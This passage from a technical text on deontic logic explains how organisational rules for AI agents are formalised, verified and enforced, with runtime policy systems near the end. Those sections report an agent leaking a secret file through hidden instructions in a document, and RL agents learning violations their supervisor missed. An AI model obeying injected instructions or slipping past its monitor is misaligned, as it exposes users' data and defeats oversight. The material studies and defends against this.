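| if the risk is at least k | red if the risk is too high | red if the risk is too high | every possible effect and its probability |
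| if it does destroy the data | green | red | which outcome is bad |
| by name | red | red | the name of the action |

Only the rule about the outcome of purging gives the two transitions different colours, so it is a poor guide for an agent deciding whether to purge. It is still useful afterwards, since the agent should re-enter the data only if they are gone. The designer can guide the agent with a rule about the choice and trigger the re-entry with a state norm.

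### Stipulating that an action ends in violation

In PDeL, the designer can also forbid purging by adding [purge]V as an axiom. The program can then prove F(purge) without any information about what purging does. This seems to forbid an action by name without marking transitions.

But V is a property of states, so the axiom makes V true in every state that purging can reach, even if the agent gets there by another action. If purging can lead from s1 back to s1, V must be true in s1, and an agent that starts there is in violation before it has purged anything. Waiting in s1 is then forbidden, and so is re-entering lost data in s4, because both actions end in s1. Giving the rule its own labelled violation atom does not help, because waiting in s1 still ends in a state where that atom is true.

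The axiom can also have factual consequences. If the designer has defined V as ¬r ∧ ¬b, [purge]V implies that purging always leaves the customer with neither a record nor a backup, so the program derives a claim about the software from a company policy. If the successor state axioms also imply that purging changes neither r nor b, the program derives that the agent cannot purge in s1.

Stipulation works better where different histories never lead to the same state. In Broersen's logic each state has only one past, as each situation does for Claßen and Delgrande, so a violation stipulated after a purge does not affect agents that did something else. In the database model, the designer can get the same result by adding a history atom p, meaning "the agent's last step was to purge", and defining V as (¬r ∧ ¬b) ∨ p. The prohibition [purge]V then follows from [purge]p, which is true whatever else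 purging does, and the axioms can leave open whether the data survived.

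## Translating a rule written by a legislator or designer into formulas

Rules usually reach a designer as sentences, and a sentence rarely settles everything that a formula needs. "A bank balance must not drop below zero" looks simple. Meyer, Weigand and Wieringa turned it into a formula in 1989, in an early application of PDeL to databases. In slightly shortened notation, Meyer gives it as:

(Balance(a, n) ∧ ¬V:update(a, m) ∧ n + m < 0) → [update(a, m)]V:update(a, m)

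Here n is the balance of account a, and update(a, m) adds the amount m, which is negative for a withdrawal. V:update(a, m) is a violation atom labelled with the action that causes the violation. If the balance is 50 and the owner withdraws 80, n + m is −30, so the withdrawal ends in a violation. Meyer explains that the rule concerns the first time the balance drops below zero, so the formula requires that there is no violation yet.

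This is a soft constraint, like the rule about returning library books. Wieringa, Weigand and colleagues (1991) explain in *The Inheritance of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* that such a rule only prescribes how people should behave, and some people won't comply.

The formula forbids too much. Suppose the account is overdrawn by 100 and the owner pays in 30. The balance is still below zero, so the deposit counts as a violation. The condition about earlier violations does not prevent this, because the label includes the amount, so a deposit of 30 and a withdrawal of 80 have different atoms. Replacing that condition with n ≥ 0 fixes this, since a violation then occurs only when the balance drops below zero. But this version allows further withdrawals from an overdrawn account. It is unclear from the English sentence whether those are breaches too, so the designer has to ask the bank.

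The designer of the database agent has more questions of this kind to answer when the company issues a full policy:

"Staff agents must not delete a customer record without a backup unless the customer has asked in writing; any such deletion must be reported within a day."

### Who is bound, and to what

The first clause binds staff agents. Wieringa and colleagues distinguish natural kinds, which an object belongs to for as long as it exists, from roles, which it can take on and lose. "Person" is a natural kind and "employee" is a role. "Staff agent" is also a role, because the company can reassign an agent. The designer therefore needs an atom staff(x) whose truth value can change from state to state, and must decide when it has to be true for the rule to apply. For the prohibition, the obvious time is when the agent deletes the record.

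The second clause doesn't say who must make the report. It could be the agent, its operator or the company's privacy officer. Wieringa and Meyer, in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, point out that deontic logic presupposes an actor who is responsible for fulfilling obligations. Suppose the company decides that the agent that deleted the record must report the deletion, even if that agent has since lost its staff role. Because there may be several agents, the colours need an agent's name, as in Sergot and Craven's system. The atom redₜ(x) marks a transition in which agent x breaks a norm, and redₛ(x) marks a state that is a violation by x.

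The designer next decides whether each clause concerns an act or a state. The company wants to prevent a state, the loss of a customer's data, but its first clause forbids an act. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, thinks this is common because people cannot be sure what their actions will lead to. One walk across a lawn does no harm, but many walks wear out the grass, so the rule is that everyone must keep off. The designer follows the wording of the first clause and uses a transition norm. A state norm suits the second clause better because what matters is whether a report exists at the end of the day.

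### Conditions and exceptions

"Without a backup" can mean that the record has no backup when the agent deletes it, or that the agent makes no backup while deleting it. An agent that backs up and deletes a record in a single step breaks the rule on the first reading but not on the second. The company chooses the first, so the norm's precondition includes ¬b(y), meaning that record y has no backup.

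The exception is also incomplete because the sentence leaves out what the customer has to ask for. The designer assumes the request must be to delete this record and defines w(y) as "a written request to delete y is on file". If the customer withdraws the request, w(y) becomes false. The full norm precondition is staff(x) ∧ ¬b(y) ∧ ¬w(y). An agent that cannot search the customer's letters could assume ¬w(y) by default.

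The policy makes "there is a backup or a written request" a necessary condition for permission to delete a record. It does not imply that an agent may delete any record that has a backup, though people easily mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Wieringa and colleagues find that analysts often write P(α) → φ when they mean P(α) ↔ φ, and call the unstated step "constraint completion". If the database designer completes the policy this way, it contradicts any later rule that forbids deletion for another reason, such as a court order.

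The opposite mistake is to write a necessary condition as a sufficient one. In one of their examples, students can enrol in a course if it is not full, and undergraduates also need permission to take a graduate course. If the first rule is written as "not full → may enrol", an undergraduate without permission may enrol in any graduate course with a free place. The rules work as intended when both conditions are written as necessary, with "may enrol → not full" for all students and "may enrol → has permission" for undergraduates in graduate courses.

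However, when several necessary conditions apply, an action must meet all of them to be permitted. If factory workers may park only in unnumbered spaces and managers only in numbered ones, a factory manager, to whom both rules apply, may not park anywhere. Wieringa and colleagues still advise designers to prefer necessary conditions, because it is hard to be sure that one has found every case in which an action should be allowed.

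The last ambiguity is in the words "any such deletion", which could refer to every deletion of a record that has no backup, or only to those that break the first clause. On the wider reading, the agent also has to report deletions that customers asked for. The designer chooses the narrower reading for now.

### Deadlines, repairs and sanctions

"Within a day" could mean within 24 hours or by the end of the next working day, and the time could run from the deletion or from its discovery. Suppose the company means 24 hours from the deletion. In the notation of Wieringa and colleagues, the designer chooses a unit of time and writes α(≤d) for doing α at most d units from now. This is shorthand for a choice between doing α now, after one unit, after two, and so on up to d. In their library example, the unit is a day, and borrowing a book leads to a state where O(return(≤30)) is true.

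A program that checks the database state by state has to store how much time has passed since a deletion. If each step lasts one hour, the designer can use an atom u(x, y, k), which means that x deleted y without authorisation k hours ago and has not reported it. The value k runs from 0 to 24, where 24 means 24 hours or more. Storing the time makes the model much larger. For one agent and one record, the atoms staff, r, b and w allow 16 states. If there is at most one unreported deletion, the clock has 26 positions, one for each value of k and one for no unreported deletion, which brings the total to 416 states. With one-minute steps, the total would be 23,072.

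Reporting a deletion fulfils the second duty but does not repair the first breach, because it does not bring the data back. If the company also wants the data restored, it needs another rule, like the earlier one about re-entering lost records.

The designer must also decide what effect a late report has. In the library example, returning an overdue book cancels the violation, but the borrower still owes the fine. Similarly, a late report can end the agent's violation while the delay stays in the company's log.

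The policy contains no sanction. Bench-Capon points out that adding one would require another agent to impose it and extra states in which that agent has done so. The designer would also have to know the sanction's purpose. A library fine can work as a charge for a longer loan, which suits both the library and the borrower. A parking fine may at least compensate the authority. If no payment could make up for the harm, the sanction has to be severe enough to deter everyone, and more severe if offenders expect to escape detection.

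### The final formulas

The translation needs these atoms and action names:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| staff(x) | x is a staff agent |
| r(y) | record y exists |
| b(y) | a backup of y exists |
| w(y) | a written request to delete y is on file |
| u(x, y, k) | x made an unauthorised deletion of y k hours ago and has not reported it |
| delete(x, y) | x deletes y |
| report(x, y) | x reports having deleted y |

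The model also needs transitions for events the agent does not control, such as a customer's letter arriving. Bench-Capon notes that designers often treat these events as the actions of an extra agent called Nature.

In the notation of Kulicki and colleagues, where 0: and 1: refer to the start and end of a transition, and with one action per agent in each step, the policy becomes:

1. □((staff(x) ∧ ¬b(y) ∧ ¬w(y)) → all(delete(x, y) → redₜ(x)))
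2. □(u(x, y, 24) → redₛ(x))
3. □all(1:u(x, y, 0) ↔ (delete(x, y) ∧ 0:(staff(x) ∧ ¬b(y) ∧ ¬w(y))))
4. □all(1:u(x, y, k+1) ↔ (¬report(x, y) ∧ 0:u(x, y, k))), for k from 0 to 22
5. □all(1:u(x, y, 24) ↔ (¬report(x, y) ∧ 0:(u(x, y, 23) ∨ u(x, y, 24))))

The five formulas apply to every agent x and every record y. Formulas 1 and 2 are the norms. The other three control the clock, which starts with an unauthorised deletion, advances with each hour without a report, and stops when a report is made. Formula 3 repeats the condition of formula 1 instead of referring to "red deletions" because, if a norm depended on a colour, even through the clock, there might no longer be a single most permissive colouring.

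Formula 2 makes a state red but does not specify when the agent must act. The green-green-green constraint does, because it makes any step from a green state to a red one red. Once an agent with no other overdue report reaches the 24th hour, every step except reporting is such a step. Until then, the agent may wait. An agent that relies on this will always report at the last moment, so if reports sometimes fail to go through, the company should set an earlier deadline.

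### Testing the translation on two cases

In the first case, a customer phones to ask for their record to be deleted. The record has no backup, and a staff agent deletes it. A written request arrives within the next hour. The agent reports the deletion after 30 hours.

| Hours since the deletion | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent has just deleted the record | the deletion is red by formula 1 |
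| 0 to 1 | the written request arrives | the deletion stays red and the clock keeps running |
| 23 to 24 | the agent waits | this step is red by the green-green-green constraint |
| 24 | there is still no report | the state is red by formula 2 |
| 30 | the agent has reported the deletion | the state is green again |

The written request makes no difference because formulas 1 and 3 evaluate w(y) at the start of the deletion, which matches the words "has asked". If the company finds this too harsh on an agent that acted on a phone call, it should change the policy, since the formulas reflect what the company wrote.

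In the second case, a written request is on file before the agent deletes a record that has no backup, and the agent never reports the deletion. Nothing is red, because w(y) is true when the agent acts. The deletion is therefore allowed, and the time limit for reporting it never starts.

The policy's author may object that the company wanted to hear about every deletion of an only copy. In that case the designer misread "any such deletion" and can correct the mistake by removing ¬w(y) from formula 3 but not from formula 1. The state then turns red after 24 hours. Someone who cannot read the formulas can still recognise a wrong result in a case like this.

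### One objective, several possible rules

The company could have pursued the same objective with rules other than those the designer was given. In *Automated Legislative Drafting*, Winkels and den Haan (1995) start from a "deep structure", a description of which behaviour is desired and which is not, and generate differently worded codes of rules from it. Bench-Capon revived this idea in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* and describes the drafter's choices as four dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the database.

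| Dimension | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Agents may delete any record, except one without a backup. | Agents may not delete any record, except one with a backup. |
| Viewpoint | You must not delete the only copy of a record. | This company always keeps a copy of its records. |
| Level of abstraction | Do not delete a record that has no backup. | Do not drop, purge or overwrite a record that has no backup. |
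| Preferred operator | You must not delete a record that has no backup. | You must back up a record before you delete it. |

The two wordings in each row have the same purpose but can have different results. "You must back up a record before you delete it" is an obligation, and an agent could claim to have met it with a backup that someone has since erased. The statement about what the company always keeps isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and a disk failure can make it false.

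The choice of operator also affects how easily a designer can enforce a rule by removing transitions from the model. If an agent has five available actions, forbidding one means removing that action's transitions, but making it obligatory means removing the transitions for the other four.

In Bench-Capon's main example, two trains travel in opposite directions on circular tracks and share a narrow tunnel. The objective is for them never to be in it together. One set of norms forbids either train to stop in the tunnel and the eastbound train to enter it unless the westbound train is well away. Giving priority to the eastbound train instead would prevent crashes equally well.

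The difference appears in a more detailed model. Suppose the westbound train has a much longer circuit, mostly out of the eastbound driver's sight. Under the first set of norms, the eastbound driver may have to wait a long time without knowing whether it is safe to go, and may eventually ignore the rule. Bench-Capon would then reverse the priority or install a signal. A designer has a similar reason to check that the database agent can find out whether b(y) and w(y) are true. Otherwise, the agent cannot know whether it is complying.

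### Vague words and concrete acts

The formulas treat "a backup exists" as either true or false. Someone has to decide, outside the logic, whether a copy on the same disk is a backup and whether a chat message counts as writing. The atoms show where such decisions are needed, because each one requires a test that a program can carry out.

Action names need a similar link to the software. The agent may have no command called "delete" but several that remove data. The designer can connect them with a formula such as:

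□all((drop(x, y) ∨ overwrite(x, y)) → delete(x, y))

The specification counts dropping or overwriting a record as a deletion, so the policy on deletion applies to both. If the designer leaves "overwrite" off the list of actions that count as deletion, an agent can replace a record with blanks without breaking the rule. The policy can stay short and abstract as long as someone keeps this list up to date.

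For traffic law, such definitions can take a lot of legal research. Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025), in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms and its Visualisation*, argue that building a law-abiding vehicle is "not solely a logic problem". In their example, an object blocks an autonomous car's lane on a German road with a solid centre line. One regulation allows drivers to pass an obstacle if they let oncoming traffic through first. Another forbids them to cross or straddle a solid line. Straightforward formulas for the two texts imply that the car must wait behind the object.

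That answer is wrong because German courts allow a driver to cross the solid line to pass an obstacle, although neither text contains this exception. The exception does not cover a vehicle that is moving or has stopped because of traffic. Passing such a vehicle counts as overtaking, which another regulation covers. The car therefore has to identify the object before it can determine which rule applies.

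The required safety distance isn't in the text of the passing rule either. According to legal commentary, it is usually one metre, and more if someone may be about to open a car door. It can be up to two metres for buses and garbage trucks, while 50 centimetres may be enough on a very narrow road. These figures are guidelines and cover only situations that courts or scholars have considered. Sasdelli and colleagues found nothing specific on parked delivery trucks and suggest treating them like garbage trucks, since people may step into the road from either.

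A designer could add all these distinctions to the model, but the car would have to detect each one with its sensors, and checking whether a manoeuvre is legal would take longer. Sasdelli and colleagues therefore want lawyers, logicians and engineers to work from a common form, in which a violation has four parts: the kind of act, the place, the person and the time. For a speed limit of 30 km/h, the act is any manoeuvre that exceeds 30 km/h and the place is any road with that limit. The conditions on person and time are always satisfied, if one ignores ambulances. Lawyers can first describe each part in general terms, and logicians and engineers can then replace the descriptions with conditions that a machine can detect.

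### The UK Highway Code as a program

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) began their translation of the UK Highway Code with its rules on junctions (170 to 183). They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into the logic programming language Prolog. One rule lets a vehicle enter a junction if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle. Drivers and autonomous cars could then use the same readable set of rules.

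The Highway Code uses "MUST" and "MUST NOT" for rules that rest on legislation, where a breach is an offence. Most of the others describe good driving with phrases such as "should" and "take extra care". Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that a program may need extra rules of common sense to apply these. Even a "MUST" rule can be vague, such as Rule 171, which requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. The sample code accompanying their discussion of this rule concerns ambulances and green lights and does not define a safe gap.

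The system assesses a breach in two stages. A monitor, like a traffic camera, records a potential violation when a vehicle goes through a red light. A validator then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter the junction. An ambulance may enter if it does not have to give way, and its violation is then "mitigated". An ordinary car's violation is "punishable".

The second stage relies on the kind of completion that Wieringa and colleagues warned about. The rules list sufficient conditions for permission to enter, and the validator treats a vehicle as lacking permission if it cannot derive permission from them. A fire engine that went through a red light would therefore commit a punishable violation until someone added a rule for fire engines.

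Sartor and colleagues ran the rules in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. The simulation assumes that the vehicles' sensors are always right. It shows that vehicles can consult the translated rules as they drive, but does not measure how accurately the translation reflects the Highway Code.

### Translation by language models

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) measured how accurately a language model translated rules. The corpus was five policy documents, 81 pages in total, from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. The system identified 443 rules in the documents' 1,663 sentences.

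The system divides the documents into sentences, and the model classifies each rule as an obligation (O), a permission (P) or a prohibition (F). The model then writes a logical formula that begins with the matching letter, and a fixed procedure converts the formula into SHACL, a standard language for checking whether data satisfy constraints. Kaewsawee and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that runs on an ordinary graphics card, so their results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

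| Type of rule | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 (94%) |
| Permission | 75 | 49 (65%) |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 (77%) |
| All | 443 | 385 (87%) |

The most common error with permissions was to classify them as obligations, which happened to 22 of the 75. Part of the difficulty is the word "may", which can give permission ("students may live off campus") or express a possibility ("approval may take a week"). The human labels had the same problem, and Kaewsawee and colleagues had to correct 12 rules wrongly labelled as permissions, including two with "may not". The errors on prohibitions could be more dangerous, because an agent might do something that the policy forbids.

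The model produced a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443 rules, or 79%. Many of the other 92 were long sentences, lists, or sentences with several clauses. The system converted these into SHACL without a formula in between. Each formula can have only one main operator, so the customer-record policy, which has a prohibition and an obligation in one sentence, would have to be split first.

A well-formed formula can still leave out part of the rule. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester." The formula means only that every student ought to pay the fee, so the resulting check tests only for payment and would pass a student who paid a month late. The missing deadline is easy to overlook when reading the formula, but a test case with a late payment would reveal the omission.

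Accuracy also depended on the kind of document. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed and false classifications, fell from 0.81 to 0.37. For permissions it was 0.04. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

The model also has to use the same names as the database the rules will check. Without constraints, it generates plausible names that match nothing in the data. In a test on 15 rules from the GDPR, the European data protection law, its names matched the official vocabulary in one case. When the system made it choose from a list of approved names and corrected small differences in spelling, they matched in 11. A person still has to write that list for each new field.

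The system recorded 12 exceptions, in which one rule overrides another, such as a registrar's power to waive a course requirement for hardship. It does not work out what follows from these exceptions, which Kaewsawee and colleagues leave to a later system based on defeasible logic.

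## Checking and enforcing the formulas on working agents

Formalizing a norm does not make an agent comply with it. The rule ¬b → [delete]V is true in the database model because the designer put V in s4, and it stays true however many unprotected records the agent deletes. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre call the task of getting agents to follow norms the "norm implementation problem" in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

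The designer can try to prove before deployment that the agent never commits a violation. Regimentation removes the forbidden transitions from the system, so violations are impossible. Enforcement leaves those transitions in place and responds to violations when they happen.

| Use of the formula | For the customer record | Knowledge of effects | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | show that the agent's program never destroys the only copy | what each action changes and leaves alone | the agent's program |
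| Regimentation | make the database reject the deletion | none if the rule names the action; every possible outcome if it names the result | control of every route to the action |
| Enforcement | notice the loss and have the data re-entered | none beforehand | a reliable record of what happened |

### Proving compliance before deployment

Suppose the agent runs a fixed program: if there is a backup, delete the record; otherwise, back it up and then delete it. The designer has to prove:

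r → [if b then delete else (back_up;delete)]¬V

The formula is true in every state of the model. From s1 the program leads through s2 to s3, and from s2 it leads directly to s3. The proof relies on the effect axioms for both actions and on frame axioms for what the actions leave unchanged, so it is only as reliable as those axioms.

A proof for one agent may no longer hold when a second agent is also acting. If the second agent erases the backup while the first runs its program from s1, the system ends in s4 whether the erasure comes just before or just after the deletion. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues therefore use a version of dynamic logic to check every order in which the agents' actions can interleave.

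Their example is a railway station. A passenger who enters the platform without a ticket commits an ordinary violation and pays a €10 fine. Being on a train without a ticket makes a special atom true, viol⊥, which no state may contain. The proof that a passenger without a ticket cannot enter and then board has four steps:

1. After entering, the passenger is on the platform and still has no ticket.
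2. After boarding from there, the passenger would be on the train without a ticket.
3. That situation makes viol⊥ true, so no such state exists.
4. Therefore [enter;board]false is true at the start.

Another of their axioms undermines this result by making boarding possible for anyone on the platform who is not yet on the train, with or without a ticket. Together with the steps above, this makes it contradictory to be on the platform without a ticket. Since anyone outside can enter, the starting situation is contradictory too, and every formula about it is provable. The rules for running the program avoid this by checking for viol⊥ before each action, and the axiom needs the same exception.

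A proof can take too long to find, even for a question that looks simple. In *The Simple Normative Systems Language*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues consider whether one set of norms is at least as permissive as another. A program can answer this in polynomial time if it has a full list of transitions. If the designer describes the agents by short programs instead, the question is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

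An agent built on a language model has no short program to analyse. The designer can still prove that certain properties hold regardless of what the agent does, but only by first limiting the actions it can take.

### Making a breach impossible

Regimenting the record rule removes the delete transition from s1, so that this formula is true:

¬b → [delete]false

The norm precondition is now part of the executability precondition, since ⟨delete⟩true has become equivalent to r ∧ b. The database server rejects the command unless it finds a backup. In Ågotnes and colleagues' language, this rule is written "¬b disables delete". They require every agent to keep at least one legal action in every state, and they reserve a label for actions that no norm may disable. A designer could give that label to waiting.

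Grossi and colleagues note that regimentation makes the system predictable but less flexible. If the designer forgot the exception for customers who ask for deletion, an agent facing such a request cannot break the rule, even when breaking it would be sensible.

Some duties cannot be regimented. Grossi and colleagues give the example of returning library books on time. Likewise, the database can reject all of an agent's other commands until the agent reports an unauthorised deletion, but it cannot stop the 24-hour deadline from passing.

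Actions with uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. Purging temporary files in s1 sometimes destroys the record as well. A designer can delete the transition from s1 to s4 in the model, but no real gate can admit only the purges that will leave the record intact. The designer could block every purge in s1 or use Grossi and colleagues' retarded precondition, which the system checks after the action instead of before it. In their notation, the rule for s1 is [V | purge]false, which means that no purge from s1 can end in a violation. The database runs the purge provisionally and undoes it if the record is gone.

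The designer then needs to know only which result is bad. But the method works only for actions that the system can reverse. Rolling back the database neither makes an agent forget a record it has viewed nor retrieves a copy it has sent to an outside firm.

### Responding to a breach

For enforcement, the database only has to detect that both the record and the backup are missing. It can then alert an operator, suspend the agent's right to delete, or activate the rule about re-entering data. Dastani and colleagues write these responses as rules that derive a new fact, such as a fine, from a violation. They assume that their system can observe every action.

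Gaps in the log affect prohibitions and obligations differently. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a prohibition counts as violated if the system can derive from its knowledge base that the forbidden thing is true. An obligation that applies, and that no exception defeats, counts as violated if the system cannot derive that it has been met. Under these definitions, a system that relies on the log will miss a forbidden deletion that was never logged, and will wrongly record a violation when an agent sends a required report that isn't logged.

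A fine or penalty score deters an agent only if the agent considers it when choosing what to do. Someone also has to impose it, and a norm requiring them to do so must also be enforced, as with the meta-norms about littering. According to Grossi and colleagues, this chain of norms ends only at a level where the system automatically prevents or punishes breaches.

### Compiling norms into a planner

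Between proving that an agent complies and blocking its actions, the designer can build the norms into the way it plans. Claßen and Delgrande showed in 2020 how to turn norms into a number that an ordinary planning program can minimise. A norm has the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. Take two norms for the record:

1. anything ⇒ not-delete
2. delete ⇒ delete with notice

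A program first finds the actions that comply with both norms, which are all the actions except deletions. Norm 2 is "exceptional" because an agent that meets its condition cannot comply with both norms. The program drops norm 1, keeps the exceptional norm and repeats the check. Deletion with notice now also passes. Norm 2 is no longer exceptional, so the program drops it, and every action passes the next round. An action's rank is the number of rounds it fails.

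| Action | Complies with both norms | Complies with norm 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything but deletion | yes | yes | 0 |
| delete with notice | no | yes | 1 |
| delete without notice | no | no | 2 |

The last step compiles the table into the situation calculus. One axiom defines bad(a, s) as the rank of action a in situation s. Another defines ideal(s), which starts at 0 and increases by the badness of each action performed. Claßen and Delgrande prove that this total always matches the total from their ranking method. A planner that reaches its goal with the lowest total therefore follows the norms as well as it can, without doing deontic reasoning itself.

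The norms need no effect axioms, but the planner still needs them to work out whether a plan achieves its goal.

The guarantee requires the ranking to be the same in every situation, which Claßen and Delgrande ensure by excluding norms that mention facts that can change. That excludes the designer's original condition, ¬b. The nearest substitute is a norm that an agent ought to back up immediately before deleting. After the first step, the compiled axiom assigns rank 1 to a deletion unless the previous action was a backup. If an agent backs up the record, waits one step and then deletes it, the deletion therefore gets the same rank as if the agent had never made a backup.

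### A supervisor for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to prefer in each state. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) attached a "normative supervisor" to such agents. Before each move, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can override weaker ones. A theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden, and the agent chooses the action it ranks highest among the rest. If every action is forbidden, the agent chooses among those that break the fewest norms.

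The main test environment was the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player wins extra points by eating ghosts that are temporarily "scared". Neufeld added a "vegan" norm against eating them. The agent can only move in four directions or stop, so the designer has to supply rules for when a move counts as eating. Since the ghosts' next moves are uncertain, the supervisor forbids any move that could reasonably end in eating one. This is the cautious kind of prohibition, ⟨α⟩V, and applying it requires knowing the possible effects of each move.

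Neufeld ran 1,000 games in each test. In a small maze with one ghost, the supervised agent ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, compared with 68.5% without supervision. Neufeld suggests that the small maze has few safe places, so losing some of its moves hurts the agent more. In the full-size maze with two ghosts, supervision no longer lowered the win rate. An agent that had not learned to hunt ghosts won 91.4% of its games and ate 0.02 ghosts per game on average, while one that had learned to hunt them won 90.7% and ate 0.043. Every violation occurred when all available moves were forbidden, nearly always because the agent was trapped between two scared ghosts. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

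The supervisor also handled a contrary-to-duty rule. In a second game, a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest. One set of norms forbids the merchant to enter dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, requires it to negotiate by giving up its goods. At one point the merchant had to pass through a dangerous area. It surrendered its goods when attacked and took the safe route the next time it had a choice.

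Filtering actions in this way leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Neufeld therefore tried to teach compliance during training, first by blocking forbidden moves while the agent learned. This backfired, because in awkward cases the agents could learn to commit violations that the supervisor did not detect. Giving the agent a second objective that punished violations worked better, and Neufeld recommends combining it with the filter. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) builds the norms into the learning procedure, which looks for the most rewarding behaviour that satisfies formulas of a stit logic.

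### AgenticRei

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, such as a database or an email service. Putting rules in the model's prompt does not guarantee that it will follow them. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) therefore put the rules in a separate program, AgenticRei, which intercepts each call before it takes effect. The program reduces the call to the actor, the action and its target, then uses the policy, without involving the language model, to decide whether to let the call through or return an error message.

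The policy language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. A designer could use all four for the customer records:

- **Permission:** an agent may delete a record that has a backup.
- **Prohibition:** no agent may delete a record that has no backup.
- **Permission with priority over the prohibition:** an agent may delete a record if the customer has asked in writing.
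- **Obligation attached to both permissions:** the agent must report the deletion within a day.
- **Dispensation:** the agent need not report deleting a test record.

Rule priorities are part of the policy, so an auditor can see why one rule prevailed. The language also supports inference over categories, so a ban on reading health information covers genetic test results once someone has declared them a kind of health information.

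AgenticRei regiments prohibitions by blocking forbidden calls, but it only enforces obligations. When it permits a call that carries an obligation, it adds a reminder to the result the agent receives, tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

Obligations in this language arise from permitted actions, whereas a contrary-to-duty rule applies after a forbidden one. Under the designer's narrow reading, the company's policy requires a report only after an unauthorised deletion. AgenticRei would block that deletion, so the duty to report would never arise. If an agent deleted the record by a route AgenticRei did not monitor, nothing would trigger the duty either.

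In a prototype on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing messages between programs. The prototype only simulates credential verification, by checking whether the named issuer is on a trusted list. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the policies with examples and do not measure how well agents complete tasks under them.

### FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, did measure this. Their system, FORGE, also intercepts calls, but it takes into account the events that may have influenced them. Designers write policies in Datalog, a language of if-then rules originally developed for querying databases. The record rule could be:

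Deny(a) :- Delete(a, y), not HasBackup(y), not WrittenRequest(y)

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so FORGE denies the deletion if it has no information about a backup or a request, which is the safe result. But if a rule denies deletion when there is a court order, missing information about the order would allow the deletion.

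FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. This lets it stop a common attack in which a document contains hidden instructions to send secrets to a stranger. An event is "tainted" if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event, and similar rules track secret information. FORGE blocks a message to an outside recipient if the message is both tainted and secret. It still allows the same kind of email if the email depends only on public information.

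In a small test of this policy and a stricter one based on security clearances, no attack succeeded. An agent with only a written warning in its prompt leaked the secret file in all five trials. In another test, five cooperating agents used a drug database that required prior approval. Without FORGE they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with it they made none. All the final answers were correct with or without FORGE, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with it and 59.4 seconds without it.

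Enforcement can help an agent finish its task. When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the reason, and the agent can try again. On simulated customer-service tasks, the average success rate across three language models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. However, one model's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

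The drawback was larger on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through tool outputs. The agent used GPT-4o, and every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| allow only tools that seem relevant | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
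| FORGE, tracking untrusted and confidential content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's policies stopped more attacks than the simple tool filter but also prevented more legitimate work. Both results depend on the policy as well as the system. The policy that checks where an action's target came from also checks whether the user requested the action, so it can permit a payment even after the agent has read an untrusted page. A newer model might complete more tasks, but FORGE's blocking does not depend on the model behaving well.

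Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will take effect, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and uses accurate facts. Some of the remaining AgentDojo attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that test. The guarantee also covers only the formal policy, which may be missing a condition if a language model translated it from English, as in PolicyKG.

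### What happens when no rule applies

Meyer defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so in a complete model every action has exactly one of the two statuses. In AgenticRei and FORGE, permission and prohibition are separate conclusions. An action can therefore have neither status, or both, and the designer must decide how to handle each case.

Under default-permit, an agent may do anything that no rule forbids, as in the most permissive colouring of a transition system. Under default-deny, the agent may do only what some rule permits. AgenticRei uses default-deny in its example policies, and it also refuses a call if the policy program crashes or takes too long. FORGE lets the designer choose the default.

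Default-permit for the undocumented archive action risks losing the only copy of a record, which is usually a worse mistake than blocking a harmless action under default-deny.

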